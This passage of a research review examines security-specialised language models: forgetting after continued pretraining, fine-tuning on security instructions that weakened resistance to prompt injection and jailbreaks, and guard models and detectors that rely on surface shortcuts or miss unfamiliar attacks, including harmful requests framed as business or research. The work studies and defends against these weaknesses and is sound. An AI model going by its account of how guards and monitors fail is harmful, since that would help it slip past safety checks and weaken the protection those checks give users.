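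The Primus corpus contains an unmeasured amount of general text, which passed through the filter and served as a form of replay. Yu and colleagues scored web pages with a small classifier and kept everything above a very low threshold. When they checked samples with GPT-4o, more than 60% of the higher-scoring text was about security, but the share fell below half around the threshold. They knew some general text could reduce forgetting but wanted security text to stay in the majority.

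Small learning rates may explain much of the small loss. Primus and the models of Salahuddin and colleagues used about $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and RedSage used $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Li and Lee trained Llama 2 at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, a rate 12 to 30 times higher, and it lost part of its chat training. Batch sizes differed too, so the comparison is rough. MiST is the exception, with a peak rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but after the security stage its developers trained it on a large amount of general instruction data, which could have repaired earlier damage.

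Ovadia and colleagues trained the 8B version of MiST from Qwen3-8B-Base but compared it with Qwen3-8B, the chat model that Qwen's developers had made from the same base. This comparison can't show what the security stage did to the base model. MiST-8B averaged 85.8 over four general tests and Qwen3-8B averaged 82.5, with nearly all of the difference coming from one test of school science. The 32B version of MiST started from the finished Qwen3-32B, so its scores give a before-and-after comparison, though only of the whole pipeline. Its four-test average rose from 89.1 to 90.7.

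### Three models on the same tests

In *RedSage*, Suryanto and colleagues ran the same set of general tests on three security models (their own, Foundation-Sec-8B and Primus) and on the three models these were trained from. The table shows the change in scores, in percentage points, after continued pretraining.

| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B | Primus | RedSage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −2.7 | −2.2 | −0.9 |
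| School science (ARC-Challenge) | +0.3 | −6.3 | −2.6 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | −2.9 | −5.6 | +0.3 |
| Continuing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | −0.8 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Resolving ambiguous references (WinoGrande) | −2.1 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | not tested | −8.9 | not tested |
| Average | −0.9 | −3.4 | −1.6 |

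MMLU is a poor guide to the other exam results. Primus lost slightly less than Foundation-Sec-8B on MMLU, but its average loss was almost four times as large. The biggest drop was in following instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. Primus was the only one of the three to start from a chat model, so it had this ability to lose. Yu and colleagues reported that after continued pretraining the model tended to complete text instead of following instructions. Li and Lee also found that their chat model drifted back towards the behaviour of its base model. We can't tell from these exams whether harm detection behaves like general knowledge, which mostly survives, or like instruction following, which is more fragile.

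Yu and colleagues repaired part of the damage by fine-tuning the model on 835 examples and then merging its weights with those of the original Llama chat model, in a ratio of three to one. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the helpfulness of conversations from 1 to 10, the merged model scored 8.29, close to the original's 8.35 and above the fine-tuned model's 7.91. In the *RedSage* tests, however, the merged model was still 4.2 points below the original at following instructions and 4.4 points below it in science.

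The repair also depended on the choice of examples. When Yu and colleagues used a larger set of 2,239 examples, the merged model scored only 7.97 on MT-Bench and also did worse on security. They attributed the difference to quality, because they had chosen the 835 examples by removing less helpful answers about security. But removing those answers also raised the share of general conversation, since both sets contained the same 339 general conversations, which made up 15% of the larger set and 41% of the smaller one. Either the better answers or that larger share could have helped. Testing the third link in the chain, that instruction tuning restores only what it contains, would require varying the share of general examples while holding their quality fixed.

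RedSage does not show how much replay helped. Its developers trained one version only on the web corpus, with 30% replay, and another only on the much smaller curated corpus, with no general text added. The two versions averaged 69.3 and 69.6, compared with 70.9 for the starting model. Replay may have protected the first version during its much longer training, or the large corpus may have done little damage. The developers also suggest that their choice of replay text may have caused the slight drop. A version trained on the same web corpus without replay would have distinguished between these explanations.

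After instruction tuning, RedSage averaged 73.3 on the general tests, compared with 65.9 for Qwen3-8B. Almost two-thirds of this lead came from the tests of everyday scenes and ambiguous references. Qwen3-8B did much worse on both than its own base model, so RedSage's lead there reflects Qwen's chat training more than any benefit from security text. RedSage was worse at following instructions, scoring 80.0 to Qwen3-8B's 85.2.

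Cisco also released an instruction-tuned version of its model. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) concludes that a security model can retain strong general abilities. The average scores in *RedSage* support this, with 69.3 for Cisco's model and 68.2 for Meta's chat version of Llama. Cisco's model was 7.2 points ahead on avoiding misconceptions but 3.2 points behind on MMLU, a slightly larger gap than the one between the two base models. Instruction tuning therefore raised some scores without restoring the lost general knowledge.

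Yu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and its accuracy. After continued pretraining, the average gap fell from 7.5 to 3.3 percentage points on security exams and stayed at about 6 on MMLU. If confidence on general questions had shifted, a detector threshold chosen before training could have stopped working. These were multiple-choice questions, though, and a model's confidence that a message is a scam might still have shifted.

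### Uneven gains within security

Security training does not improve every security skill. In the RedSage team's tests, Foundation-Sec-8B scored 9.6 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B at matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses, but 2.9 points lower on SecBench, a general security exam. Kassianik and colleagues had also found a small drop on SecBench. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version trained to reason before answering. It beat Meta's chat model on eight of ten security benchmarks, leading by 35.9 points on attack-technique extraction, but had no advantage on the other two.

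The largest gains tend to be on tasks that closely resemble the training text. Vulnerability records are a major part of most security corpora, and CTIBench-RCM tests models on such records. Ovadia and colleagues warn that benchmarks and training corpora often draw on the same public sources. They removed about 3.8% of their candidate training samples for overlapping with the tests, but note that their filter could have missed paraphrases.

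Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models on a task less like the usual exams. The models read descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and had to assign each threat to one or more of six standard categories, such as spoofing, tampering and denial of service. Some of the models, including Cisco's instruction-tuned model, had received extra training on security or telecommunications, and the others were their general counterparts. Varying the prompts and the way the models generated text gave 52 configurations.

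The specialised models did not consistently beat the general ones. Larger models usually did better but were still not reliable enough for practical use. Some outputs were unusable because they invented categories, gave explanations that contradicted the chosen label, or contained no answer. With only six threats, getting one more right or wrong could change a model's ranking, so the study can't measure small differences. It suggests that knowledge gained from security documents may not transfer to a new way of sorting the same kind of material.

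### The missing test of harm detection

Researchers mostly set out to measure what these models know. Kassianik and colleagues excluded tests that emphasised behaviour over factual understanding because they mainly wanted to find out what a pretrained model knows. The main RedSage tests cover knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and the use of security tools. Salahuddin and colleagues report results only on security exams. Bayer and colleagues had their model classify tweets by relevance to security experts, not by harmfulness.

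Two teams looked at safety. Yu and colleagues tested how Primus responded to attacks and harmful prompts. Ovadia and colleagues mention a preliminary safety evaluation of MiST but caution that it does not establish safety against adaptive or multi-turn attacks. Neither team reports testing whether its model can still recognise fraud, threats or encouragement of self-harm in someone else's message.

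The closest test of harm detection in the standard exams is a part of MMLU called "moral scenarios", in which a model reads short descriptions of people's actions and decides whether they are clearly wrong. It makes up about 6% of the questions, so if a model's accuracy on it fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, the total MMLU score would fall by only 1.3 points. The MMLU drops reported above are all small, and each is compatible with either a sizeable loss on this part or no loss. Even this part is an imperfect test of detection, because the actions it describes are often blatantly wrong, unlike a romance scammer's messages.

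The models from Cisco, Trend Micro and the RedSage team are public, and so are the models they were built from. Researchers could test each pair on the same set of scams, threats and harmless messages without any new training, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Refusal after training on security instructions

The clearest evidence that security training can make a model less safe comes from instruction tuning. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) assembled 54,928 pairs of security instructions and answers and fine-tuned seven open models on them. The fine-tuned models scored up to 92.50% on CyberMetric, an exam in security knowledge, but became less resistant to attack. One such attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model receives to get it to follow them instead of its original ones. Llama 3.1 8B's score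 against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

In a follow-up paper, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), the same group repeated the evaluation with garak, an open-source tool that sends a model many kinds of attack and scores the replies. All four models they tested became less safe after fine-tuning. Mistral 7B, for instance, failed 9.1% of the prompt-injection tests before fine-tuning and 68.7% afterwards. Because the two evaluation tools agree, the first result is unlikely to be an artefact of the scoring. But the group used their own dataset both times, so the results don't show whether other security data would have the same effect.

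Yu and colleagues also used garak, on the merged version of Primus, and got a very different result. They do not explain whether a higher score is safer, but it probably is, because the original Llama chat model scored 90.0% on a test of toxic output, which would be implausibly high as a failure rate. The table shows four of the nine tests, including the three whose scores changed most.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Primus, merged |
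|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Requests for malware | 14.3% | 29.0% |
| Toxic output | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Resisting false answers | 59.7% | 84.2% |

Yu and colleagues report no significant differences, which is hard to reconcile with changes of 12 to 25 points. If higher scores are safer, Primus became more resistant to jailbreaks and requests for malware and slightly more prone to toxic output. So a model can be trained on 2.8 billion tokens of mostly security text and then instruction-tuned without an overall collapse in safety. However, the team tested only the merged model, a quarter of which came from the original chat model. That quarter may have restored refusals that the earlier stages had weakened.

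Developers sometimes intend a security model to refuse fewer requests. An analyst may have good reason to ask for a sample phishing email or an explanation of how a piece of malware spreads. Kassianik and colleagues list restrictive safety guardrails among the obstacles that security professionals face when they use commercial models. They also describe WhiteRabbitNeo, an earlier family of security models, as an attempt to build uncensored models for offensive security work.

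### Learned compliance or lost knowledge

A simple explanation for the CyberLLMInstruct results is that many of the training pairs consist of a malicious request and an answer that complies with it. A model trained on thousands of these pairs learns to comply. It could still detect that the requests are harmful, since detection and refusal can be separate processes inside a model. In that case, fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour without removing any of its knowledge about harm.

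ElZemity, Arief and Li partly tested this explanation in the follow-up paper. They reworded the training pairs to add safety precautions and ethical considerations, while keeping the technical content. They report that models trained on the reworded data could keep or even improve their safety without losing technical usefulness. Both versions covered the same subject matter, so security content alone can't account for the damage, and the way the answers handled harmful requests must have mattered a good deal.

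This fits learned compliance better than forgetting, but it doesn't rule forgetting out. The reworded answers contain explicit statements about harm, which could have retaught the model something that the original data would have erased. A cleaner test would be to give each malicious request to the models trained on the original pairs and ask only whether it is harmful. If they still answered correctly as often as before, with no more false alarms, they would have kept their knowledge of what is harmful and lost only the tendency to refuse.

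There is also evidence that a model can become more compliant without malicious examples. The AdaptLLM models in Cisco's test gave far more harmful replies than their control, although their developers did not intend to train them on malicious requests. Training on almost any large set of helpful answers may weaken refusals somewhat. If so, the malicious pairs in CyberLLMInstruct may have strengthened an effect that ordinary security instructions would also produce. Fine-tuning a copy of each model on the same number of harmless security questions would show how much of the drop came from the malicious pairs.

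Prompt injection makes the result even harder to interpret, because a model can fail by following a harmless injected instruction, such as an order to reply with a particular word. Its mistake is to follow the wrong person's instructions, and avoiding that may not require recognising harm. The fall from 0.95 to 0.15 is therefore strong evidence that the model became easier to manipulate, but very weak evidence about whether it could still identify a scam.

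### Similarity to the original safety training

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that the loss of safety also depends on how closely the new data resemble the data used for a model's original safety training. They measured this resemblance by comparing the model's internal representations of the two datasets. Models fine-tuned on less similar data were more robust, with harmfulness scores up to 10.33% lower than those of models fine-tuned on very similar data.

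Developers commonly include requests for malware, phishing and hacking in safety training, paired with refusals. A security instruction set can pair nearly the same requests with helpful answers, which teaches the opposite response. CyberLLMInstruct is an extreme case. Vulnerability records look much less like safety training data, so training on them should damage refusals less. The garak results for Primus are at least consistent with this.

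The finding also gives some reason to doubt that detection of harms outside security would suffer most. If similarity matters subject by subject, security instructions should weaken a model's refusals to write malware more than its refusals to help with a romance scam. Similarly, Li and Lee found that toxicity rose mainly for prompts that resembled the new text. But Hsiung and colleagues compared whole datasets and measured overall harmfulness, so the prediction for separate subjects is an extrapolation. They also measured whether models would produce harmful content, not whether the models could recognise it.

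## Why detectors miss harms that their training data did not contain

Many kinds of detectors miss harms absent from their training data, even detectors that never had a broader ability to lose. The third link in the claim, that instruction tuning restores detection only for the harms in its data, therefore depends on how well a detector generalizes beyond its labelled examples. Most of the evidence comes from small, single-purpose detectors, not from security language models.

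### How labels become a rule

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 100 phishing emails and 100 harmless messages. Every phishing email contains a link, and so do 10 of the harmless messages. All the phishing emails are also deceptive, but deception is harder to detect. The detector finds signs of it in only 60 of them and, mistakenly, in 5 harmless messages.

The simplest detectors give each feature a weight and add up the weights of the features present in a message. At the start, this one gives every message a 0.5 probability of being harmful. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight of feature $j$ is the average, over all the training messages, of

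$$(p - z)\,x_j,$$

where $p$ is the detector's probability that the message is harmful, $z$ is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one, and $x_j$ is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if not. One step of size 1 raises the weight of links by 0.225 and the weight of deception by 0.138. As the link weight grows, the detector gets the phishing emails right because of their links. The difference $p - z$ then shrinks for those emails, and with it the pressure to learn about deception. A romance scam without a link ends up with a much lower score than a phishing email.

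Any feature that separates the two classes lowers the loss, whether or not it relates to harm, and the features that separate them most easily gain weight fastest. Language models learn far richer features, but when they are trained to give a one-word answer such as "harmful", any feature that separates the classes lowers their loss too.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the problem formally for models that developers have fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Training minimises the expected loss

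$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_{\theta'}(x), z)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is its label (benign or attack), $D$ is the training data and $f_{\theta'}$ is the fine-tuned model. Let $\phi(x)$ be a surface feature of the prompt, such as a particular word. If

$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z),$$

the model can minimise the loss by rejecting every prompt that has the feature, whatever its intent. Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another.

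When the labels are correct, the true intent determines the label, so no surface feature can carry more information about the label than the true intent does. The condition that a surface feature be more informative than intent can still hold if "intent" means only the part of the intent that the model can detect. In the phishing example, the true intent carries 1 bit of information about the label, the presence of a link carries 0.76 bits, and the signs of deception that the detector registers carry 0.28 bits.

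A developer can weaken such a shortcut by adding training examples that break it, such as scams without links and harmless newsletters with many links. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless prompts that look like attacks, though they say it is unclear how this would affect the balance between catching attacks and serving ordinary users.

### Position, trigger words and topic

Li and colleagues looked for shortcuts in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one part of the prompt and treat another part only as data. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of desirable and undesirable replies. Every test prompt was harmless, so any refusal was a false alarm.

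One test of position put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt. On MMLU questions, the original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of first questions and 4% of second questions. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second questions. After SecAlign, it refused 3.5% and 34%. Mistral refused 62% of second questions after StruQ and 90% after SecAlign. These effects are very large, but both defences are meant to stop a model from obeying extra instructions in a prompt. A model that refuses a second question may be applying that training too broadly, rather than following a cue unrelated to its training goal.

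To test the effect of trigger words, Li and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models and five separate filters 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. They then removed the trigger words and tested the filters again. The table shows how often each filter rejected harmless prompts.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
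| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because the ordinary prompts came from different collections. Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAIv2's false alarms by 30 points but LakeraGuard's by only 11, although LakeraGuard had the largest gap between the first two columns. Something else about those prompts must have caused LakeraGuard's other false alarms. The fine-tuned chat models were less affected, rejecting 0% to 16% of the prompts with trigger words, compared with 7% for the original Llama and 3% for the original Mistral.

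Of the three tests, the topic test is the most relevant to out-of-domain harms, but it is also the weakest. Average accuracy on three academic exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to topics missing from the defence data, but they did not test familiar topics for comparison. Five of the six published averages also match those from the two-question test to within a tenth of a point, so the question's position probably explains this drop too. When a question came first, Llama with StruQ scored 60% on MMLU, not far below the original model's 68%.

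A detector that relies on trigger words should flag harmless prompts that contain them and miss harmful prompts that don't. These experiments tested only for false alarms, which are indirect evidence about misses.

### Seven families of web attack

Researchers have tested how detectors miss harms absent from their training data most thoroughly on attacks against websites. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studies a system in which a fast detector reads every request to a website, closes most of them as harmless, and escalates the rest to a slower model or a person. An attack that the detector closes gets no further examination.

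They held out each of seven attack families in turn, both from the training data and from the data used to set thresholds and adjust probabilities. Each detector was allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests, so the share of attacks it escalated is its recall at a false positive rate of about 5%.

The harmless requests came from ordinary browsing on 692 real websites. Kisielewicz and colleagues created the attacks by inserting publicly known attack strings into single fields of such requests. This removed a shortcut in the original benchmark, where every attack arrived in the same kind of request. A classifier that could not see the attack strings had separated those attacks from harmless traffic with an AUROC of 1.000. After the change, the same classifier scored 0.496, about the same as guessing.

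The team trained three detectors on the known families: ModernBERT, a language model with 149 million parameters; Laya, a 421-million-parameter model designed to answer classification questions; and a simple statistical model that weighs short sequences of characters. They compared these with two commercially hosted models, Jev and Clef, which return a probability in answer to a question and were not trained on the team's data. The table shows the percentage of each held-out family that each detector escalated. The ModernBERT figures are averages over three training runs.

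| Held-out family | Attacks tested | ModernBERT | Laya, fine-tuned | Character model | Jev | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2,839 | 98 | 94 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Path traversal | 2,858 | 56 | 32 | 3 | 99 | 98 |
| Command execution | 1,162 | 98 | 97 | 86 | 98 | 98 |
| SQL injection | 427 | 94 | 93 | 68 | 99 | 99 |
| Log4Shell | 104 | 82 | 98 | 36 | 100 | 99 |
| XML external entities | 35 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
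| Shellshock | 23 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The trained detectors did well on most unfamiliar attack families but badly on path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folders a website is meant to share. They could detect most of these attacks when their training data included the family. On the same set of traversal requests, ModernBERT escalated 99.8% when trained with the family and 55.4% when trained without it. Laya fell from 99.3% to 31.1%, and the character model from 97.3% to 2.1%.

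The result also depended heavily on chance. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times with the same settings and the same data, which contained no traversal attacks. The ten versions escalated between 50% and 81% of the traversal attacks. Three of them shared a random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, but escalated 53%, 55% and 81% because the graphics processor's arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. Yet every version escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the families in its training data. Many different rules fit the training data almost equally well, so the data do not determine which one a detector learns.

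ModernBERT was often confident when it was wrong. Over the ten runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of traversal attacks a probability below 0.05 of being attacks. In three of those runs, its AUROC for these attacks still averaged 0.889, so it usually scored them above harmless requests. The problem came partly from converting scores into probabilities, which any operator would have to do. In the data available for this step, low and middling scores came almost entirely from harmless requests, so the conversion gave requests with those scores a very low probability of being attacks. Choosing a threshold by the number of false alarms instead recovers some of the attacks. But when the team allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless requests, even the version that had caught 81% of traversal attacks caught 6%.

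The way the benchmark encoded punctuation explains part of the character model's failure. The benchmark's tools wrote certain punctuation marks in an encoded form that ordinary browsers rarely use. One such code appeared in at least 67% of the attacks in four families, in 0.2% of harmless requests and in none of the traversal attacks. When the team decoded all the requests and retrained the model, its recall fell from 88% to 15% on held-out cross-site scripting and from 86% to 14% on held-out command execution. Its apparent ability to recognise new attacks had depended mostly on the encoding. ModernBERT's results hardly changed after decoding, so its trouble with traversal must have another cause, which the experiment does not identify.

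#### The hosted models

Jev and Clef escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. This could mean that broad training gives a model a general idea of what an attack looks like. But Kisielewicz and colleagues caution that the two models may have seen these attacks in pretraining, since the attack strings are public and neither company fully documents its training data. Holding a family out of the team's own data does not remove it from the data used to pretrain the models.

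The team tried to get around this by testing the models on attacks against software flaws published after their release. Jev escalated all nine attacks that postdated its release, and Clef escalated four of the five that postdated its own. But these attacks were few, belonged to known types, and came from the templates of an automated scanner, whose requests look unusual even without an attack. The team took 62 similar requests and replaced the attack in each with an ordinary value, such as a search term. Jev still escalated 37% of these harmless requests and Clef 27%, far above the intended 5%.

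Training on older scanner requests made the shortcut much stronger. A ModernBERT model trained on attacks on flaws from 2015 to 2024 caught 99% of attacks on flaws from 2025 and 2026, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless twins, so recall alone would overstate how well it generalised. A classifier without access to any of the submitted values caught 93% of the recent attacks.

Broad pretraining did not always give better detection, either. On a collection of artificial web traffic from 2007, ModernBERT escalated at least 83% of each held-out family, while Jev escalated only 10% of one family. Most of the attack families there shared a formatting quirk that the trained detectors could learn, and the harmless requests contained so much odd text that Jev rated most of them suspicious.

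#### What the web attacks imply for security models

These are attack families held out of training, not harms from outside the training domain. Kisielewicz and colleagues also note that they trained only small detectors. Foundation-Sec-8B has about 54 times as many parameters as ModernBERT, and a larger model might learn a more general rule from the same labels.

The team also tested Laya without fine-tuning, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The untuned model could barely tell attacks from harmless traffic, so it had little detection ability to forget. It escalated at most 23% of any family, while the model fine-tuned on the other six families escalated 32% of traversal attacks. Fine-tuning therefore raised Laya's recall on the missing family, but it also made Laya more confident when it was wrong. The fine-tuned model gave 76% of traversal attacks a probability below 0.05,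 while the untuned model gave none of them a probability that low.

### Altered attacks and unfamiliar prompts

A detector can also fail on modified versions of attacks it has learned. In an appendix to *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) describe fine-tuning Llama Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter guard model from Meta. Before fine-tuning, it missed 59% of the malicious prompts in their dataset and raised no false alarms. Afterwards, it classified the whole dataset correctly. When they altered the content of the attacks but kept the structure of the task, the fine-tuned model missed 85 out of 100.

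The perfect score is not very informative, because Wang and colleagues describe training and testing on the same dataset, and the model may have memorised the examples. The 85 misses are better evidence that it had learned features specific to those examples. They do not show that fine-tuning made the model worse, because the team did not run the original model on the altered attacks. Fine-tuning did real damage if the original model would have missed 59 of them, but helped a little if it would have missed 95.

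Finished guard models show a similar weakness on prompts written to be new. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. All nine models in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

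These gaps come partly from the different mix of prompts in each set. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 7% of the new ones were, so a guard that rarely flags anything would score much lower on the new set even if it detected harm equally well on both. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, caught 21.8% of harmful prompts over the whole test and correctly passed 97.3% of harmless ones. If those rates were the same on both sets, the difference in mix alone would produce a gap of about 24 points, close to the measured gap of 26.

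Qwen3Guard's drop is too large for this explanation. Calculations from the published totals show that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in its training data, but acknowledges that this is unproven and that the new prompts may differ in style or be harder. Some of the new prompts are also ambiguous, since a question about a company's procedures can be innocent. Two annotators could agree that such a prompt is harmful, while a guard without further context could reasonably let it pass.

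Qwen3Guard was the most stable model when Young changed the wording of its instructions, with overall accuracy varying by only one percentage point across seven prompt templates. It also had the largest gap on new content, although Young suggests that such stability may indicate good generalisation. A developer who rewords the instructions and gets the same score has learned little about how the model will handle unfamiliar harms.

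### When detection carries over

In other experiments, detectors performed much better on unfamiliar data. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained small guard models on one of three collections of safe and unsafe prompts and tested them on all three. The table gives the F1 scores on unsafe prompts for their largest model, which has 304 million parameters. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) and has a maximum of 100.

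| Training data | Test: AEGIS2.0 | Test: WildGuardMix | Test: ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

Scores on each test were highest when the training data came from the same collection. Training on another collection lowered the score by 6 to 20 points, a real loss but far smaller than the character model's near-total failure on path traversal. However, a new collection does not necessarily contain new kinds of harm, and the three may overlap a good deal. Islam and Surdeanu's finding is more relevant to security models. Their guard also remained robust to risk categories absent from its training data, which is evidence against the idea that a detector can recognise only the harms it was trained on.

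Their training method may have helped. For many of the prompts, the model also had to learn which words made them safe or unsafe, using labels generated by another language model. An otherwise similar model that learned only the overall label scored almost the same on AEGIS2.0 after training on it, 87.4 against 87.5. But the model that also learned from word labels did better in all six tests on a different collection, by 0.1 to 8.7 points. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, but the pattern is what one would expect if the extra labels steered the model away from features that happened to separate the classes in one collection.

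Its decisions nonetheless depended on very few words. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words in each prompt that the model had marked as most unsafe, its F1 on AEGIS2.0 fell from 87.8 to 37.8. Relying on so few words may be appropriate when a prompt names a weapon or a drug, but a romance scammer's messages may not contain any word that looks unsafe on its own. A detector of this kind could therefore generalise well to new topics with explicit language and still miss harms that emerge over a long conversation.

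Martin and Roger (2026) found in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that training on one harm-classification task partly carries over to related ones.

These results probably differ partly because some held-out harms resemble the training harms more than others do. In the web experiment, ModernBERT came within two points of Jev on four of the seven held-out families, which suggests that those four shared useful features with the families in its training data. Path traversal apparently shared fewer. Phishing and romance scams both involve deception, but phishing also comes with links, imitation login pages and technical vocabulary. A detector that has learned to recognize phishing by those features will find few of them in a romance scam where a stranger asks for money for hospital bills.

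Broader training data should help for the same reason. A feature that separates harmful from harmless cases across fraud, threats and self-harm is more likely to be related to harm than one that works only for malware. Islam and Surdeanu's results are consistent with this, but neither they nor Kisielewicz and colleagues varied breadth while keeping the amount of data fixed. Jev and Clef could have succeeded because their training was broad or because they had already seen the attacks.

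A detector learns a boundary between two classes, so the harmless examples matter too. When Kisielewicz and colleagues replaced the browsing traffic with artificial requests to a single web shop, the character model caught 48% of held-out traversal attacks instead of 3%, and ModernBERT caught 83%. The attacks were the same, but they differed more from the new harmless examples. If a security model's harmless examples are all routine system logs and technical questions, friendly conversation is also outside its training data, so the model might miss romance scams or flag innocent affection.

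### Missing coverage and forgetting

The guard models also provide a simple example of missing coverage. Li and colleagues list Llama Prompt Guard 2 among filters for prompt injection, which is a security problem. When Islam and Surdeanu tested it on the unsafe prompts in AEGIS2.0, its F1 was 8.5, while their own model of the same size, trained on that collection, scored 86.6. There is no reason to think the filter had ever been good at this task, which was outside its speciality.

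Likewise, a miss by a security language model shows only a gap in coverage, unless the starting model caught the same case. In the invented example, recall on romance scams fell from 0.80 to 0.30. Suppose the model flagged 25 of the 100 scams both before and after security training, 55 only before, 5 only after and 15 never. Of the 70 scams that the finished model misses, it may have forgotten how to detect 55, while the starting model also missed the other 15.

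Even those 55 could partly reflect chance. Ten versions of ModernBERT trained on identical data differed by up to 31 points in the share of traversal attacks they caught. If security models vary nearly as much between runs, a comparison based on one trained model could make forgetting look far worse than it usually is, or hide it.

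## A security model that called ordinary activity malicious

Most of the detectors described so far failed by missing attacks. The security model in Del Rosario (2025), *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, instead labeled most ordinary activity malicious, and it did no better with a prompt stating that most activity is harmless. This is the closest thing to published evidence of lock-in in a security language model.

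The model reads traces, which are logs of what AI agents have done. For each step, a trace lists the time, the agent, the tool and whether the step succeeded. In one kind of attack, an agent queries a database, a second agent compresses the result and a third uploads it to an outside server. Each step can look harmless on its own, so the model has to judge the whole sequence.

### Three rounds of training

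Del Rosario started with *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, an instruction-tuned security model from Cisco's Foundation AI, and trained it further with LoRA on a set of 80,851 examples. This round had 1,500 updates of eight examples each, so it covered only about 15% of the set.

Two shorter rounds followed, one on 111 examples about attacks on AI agents and one on 30 examples aimed at the remaining weaknesses. Each round had 500 updates of eight examples each, or about 36 passes over the 111 examples and 133 over the 30. Counting repeats, these 141 examples made up 40% of the training data.

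The loss in these rounds fell to 0.038, which corresponds to a probability of about 96% for each correct token. Del Rosario interprets the loss curves as successful adaptation without overfitting, but a model that had memorised a few dozen examples would also reach a very low loss. Biderman and colleagues found heavy forgetting after only 16 passes over a much larger set of programming questions, although they trained all the weights.

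Accuracy on a 70-question security quiz rose from 42.86% for the starting model to 61.4%, 67.1% and 74.29% after the three rounds. The first gain is the most convincing, because Del Rosario wrote the quiz and then used the model's gaps on it to choose the later examples. The quiz also barely tests for false alarms. In one published question, an agent reads some files and uploads the same amount of data to an external site. The correct answer is data exfiltration (theft of data), which a model that treated all activity as an attack would also choose.

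Del Rosario reports no catastrophic forgetting, but bases this only on security questions. One of the source datasets covers 14 categories of harmful content, so the training data included some harms outside security, but no test measured whether the model could still recognise them.

### The test on 30 traces

Del Rosario then gave the final model 15 malicious and 15 benign traces and asked it to label each as benign, suspicious or malicious.

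| Actual class | Labelled benign | Labelled suspicious | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Benign | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The model classified no traces as benign. The published confusion matrix lists six malicious traces under "predicted benign", but a note beneath it clarifies that the model had classified them as suspicious.

Some verdicts are hard to defend. The model labelled a routine check of disk space as an attempt to exhaust the system's resources, and it labelled a workflow that read a spreadsheet and drew a chart as harmful. But when an agent read a file of user accounts and sent a request to attacker.com, the model rated the trace as only suspicious.

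The test used only 15 malicious and 15 benign traces, so its estimates are imprecise. The model flagged 9 of the malicious traces, which gives a 95% interval for recall of roughly 36% to 80%. It also flagged 10 of the benign traces as malicious, which gives an interval for the false positive rate of about 42% to 85%. It labeled none of the benign traces as benign, but that result is compatible with a model that would label up to a fifth of such traces as benign. The test also used a compressed 4-bit copy of the model, while the quiz used a more precise version, so compression could account for part of the gap between the two results.

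### How the training mix sets expectations

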